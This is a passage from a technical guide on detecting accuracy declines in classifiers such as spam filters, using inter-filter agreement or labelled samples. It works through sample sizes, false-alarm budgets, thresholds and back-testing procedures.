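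*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through e-detectors, a type of sequential test, and the detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends counting a monitor's alarms on clean data and testing for dependence before relying on its guarantee.

Rare classes have little effect on overall agreement. Suppose that 1% of emails are spam, and two filters each have a specificity of 0.99, with sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the first filter's sensitivity drops to 0.5, overall agreement falls only from 97.78% to 97.54%. Detecting this change takes about 62,000 emails per segment.

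The operator needs much less data when looking only at emails that at least one filter flagged. The share of these that both flagged falls from 25% to 14%, and detecting that fall takes about 220 flagged emails, or 7,600 emails in all. This share also depends on how common spam is, so a change in the proportion of spam can set off the alarm too.

In Li's tests, separate monitors for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a single monitor for all topics never did with the same labelling budget. But dividing the items into more groups leaves fewer items in each and requires correcting for more comparisons.

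### When labels are the better buy

In the earlier table, detecting a change from agreement takes four to six times as many items as detecting it from labels. For a service that handles thousands of items a day, those items cost almost nothing, whereas 200 labels a week add up to 10,400 a year. A clinic that sees 50 patients a week would need more than four months to collect 890 cases, and should probably label a sample instead. Labeling can also detect concept changes and errors the classifiers share.

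Labelling only the items on which the classifiers disagree needs fewer labels, but it misses declines that both classifiers share. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this approach to check whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one, and raised no false alarms in the 2,406 streams where the new version was no worse.

### Choosing the length and the threshold

The following procedure combines these calculations. The example is a service with 500 emails a day and three filters, which have the usual accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

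1. *Choose the smallest decline worth acting on.* Here it is a fall in filter 1's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8, which lowers its agreement with filter 2 from 0.74 to 0.68.
2. *Choose the longest acceptable delay, and make segments no longer than half of it.* A decline can start in the middle of a segment, so the first segment to show it fully may end almost two segment lengths later. With a limit of two weeks, each segment is a week, or 3,500 emails.
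3. *Set a false-alarm budget.* A 5% chance per year over 156 comparisons gives a multiplier of 3.60.
4. *Calculate the sample size.* The formula gives (3.60 + 0.84)² × 0.41 / 0.06² ≈ 2,250 independent emails, so a week is enough unless dependence inflates the variance by more than a factor of about 1.5. If it does, the operator has to accept a longer delay, watch for larger declines only, or buy labels.
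5. *Set the threshold from the standard error.* The difference between two weeks has a standard error of 1.05 points, so the alarm goes off when agreement moves by more than 3.8 points, below 70.2% or above 77.8%. Rises count because they can indicate shared errors. Each pair needs its own threshold.

The operator should then fix the monitor's settings on one period of past data and test the complete monitor on a later period. The data must stay in its original order, because shuffling would remove the dependence over time that causes many false alarms.

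The first test is to run the monitor over a long stretch in which labels show that accuracy was stable. The budget allows about one false alarm in 20 years, so even two alarms in two years would mean that the noise is larger than the formula allows for. The second test is to add artificial declines by reversing 11% of filter 1's correct labels from a random date onwards, and to repeat this for many dates. The monitor should detect at least 80% of these declines within two weeks.

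Random reversals produce independent errors, which are the easiest kind to detect. The test should therefore also include every real decline for which labels exist, and some artificial ones in which all the filters fail on the same emails. It should also run a monitor based on 200 random labels a week on the same streams, with the same limit on false alarms. If that monitor detects more of the real declines in time, the operator should pay for the labels.
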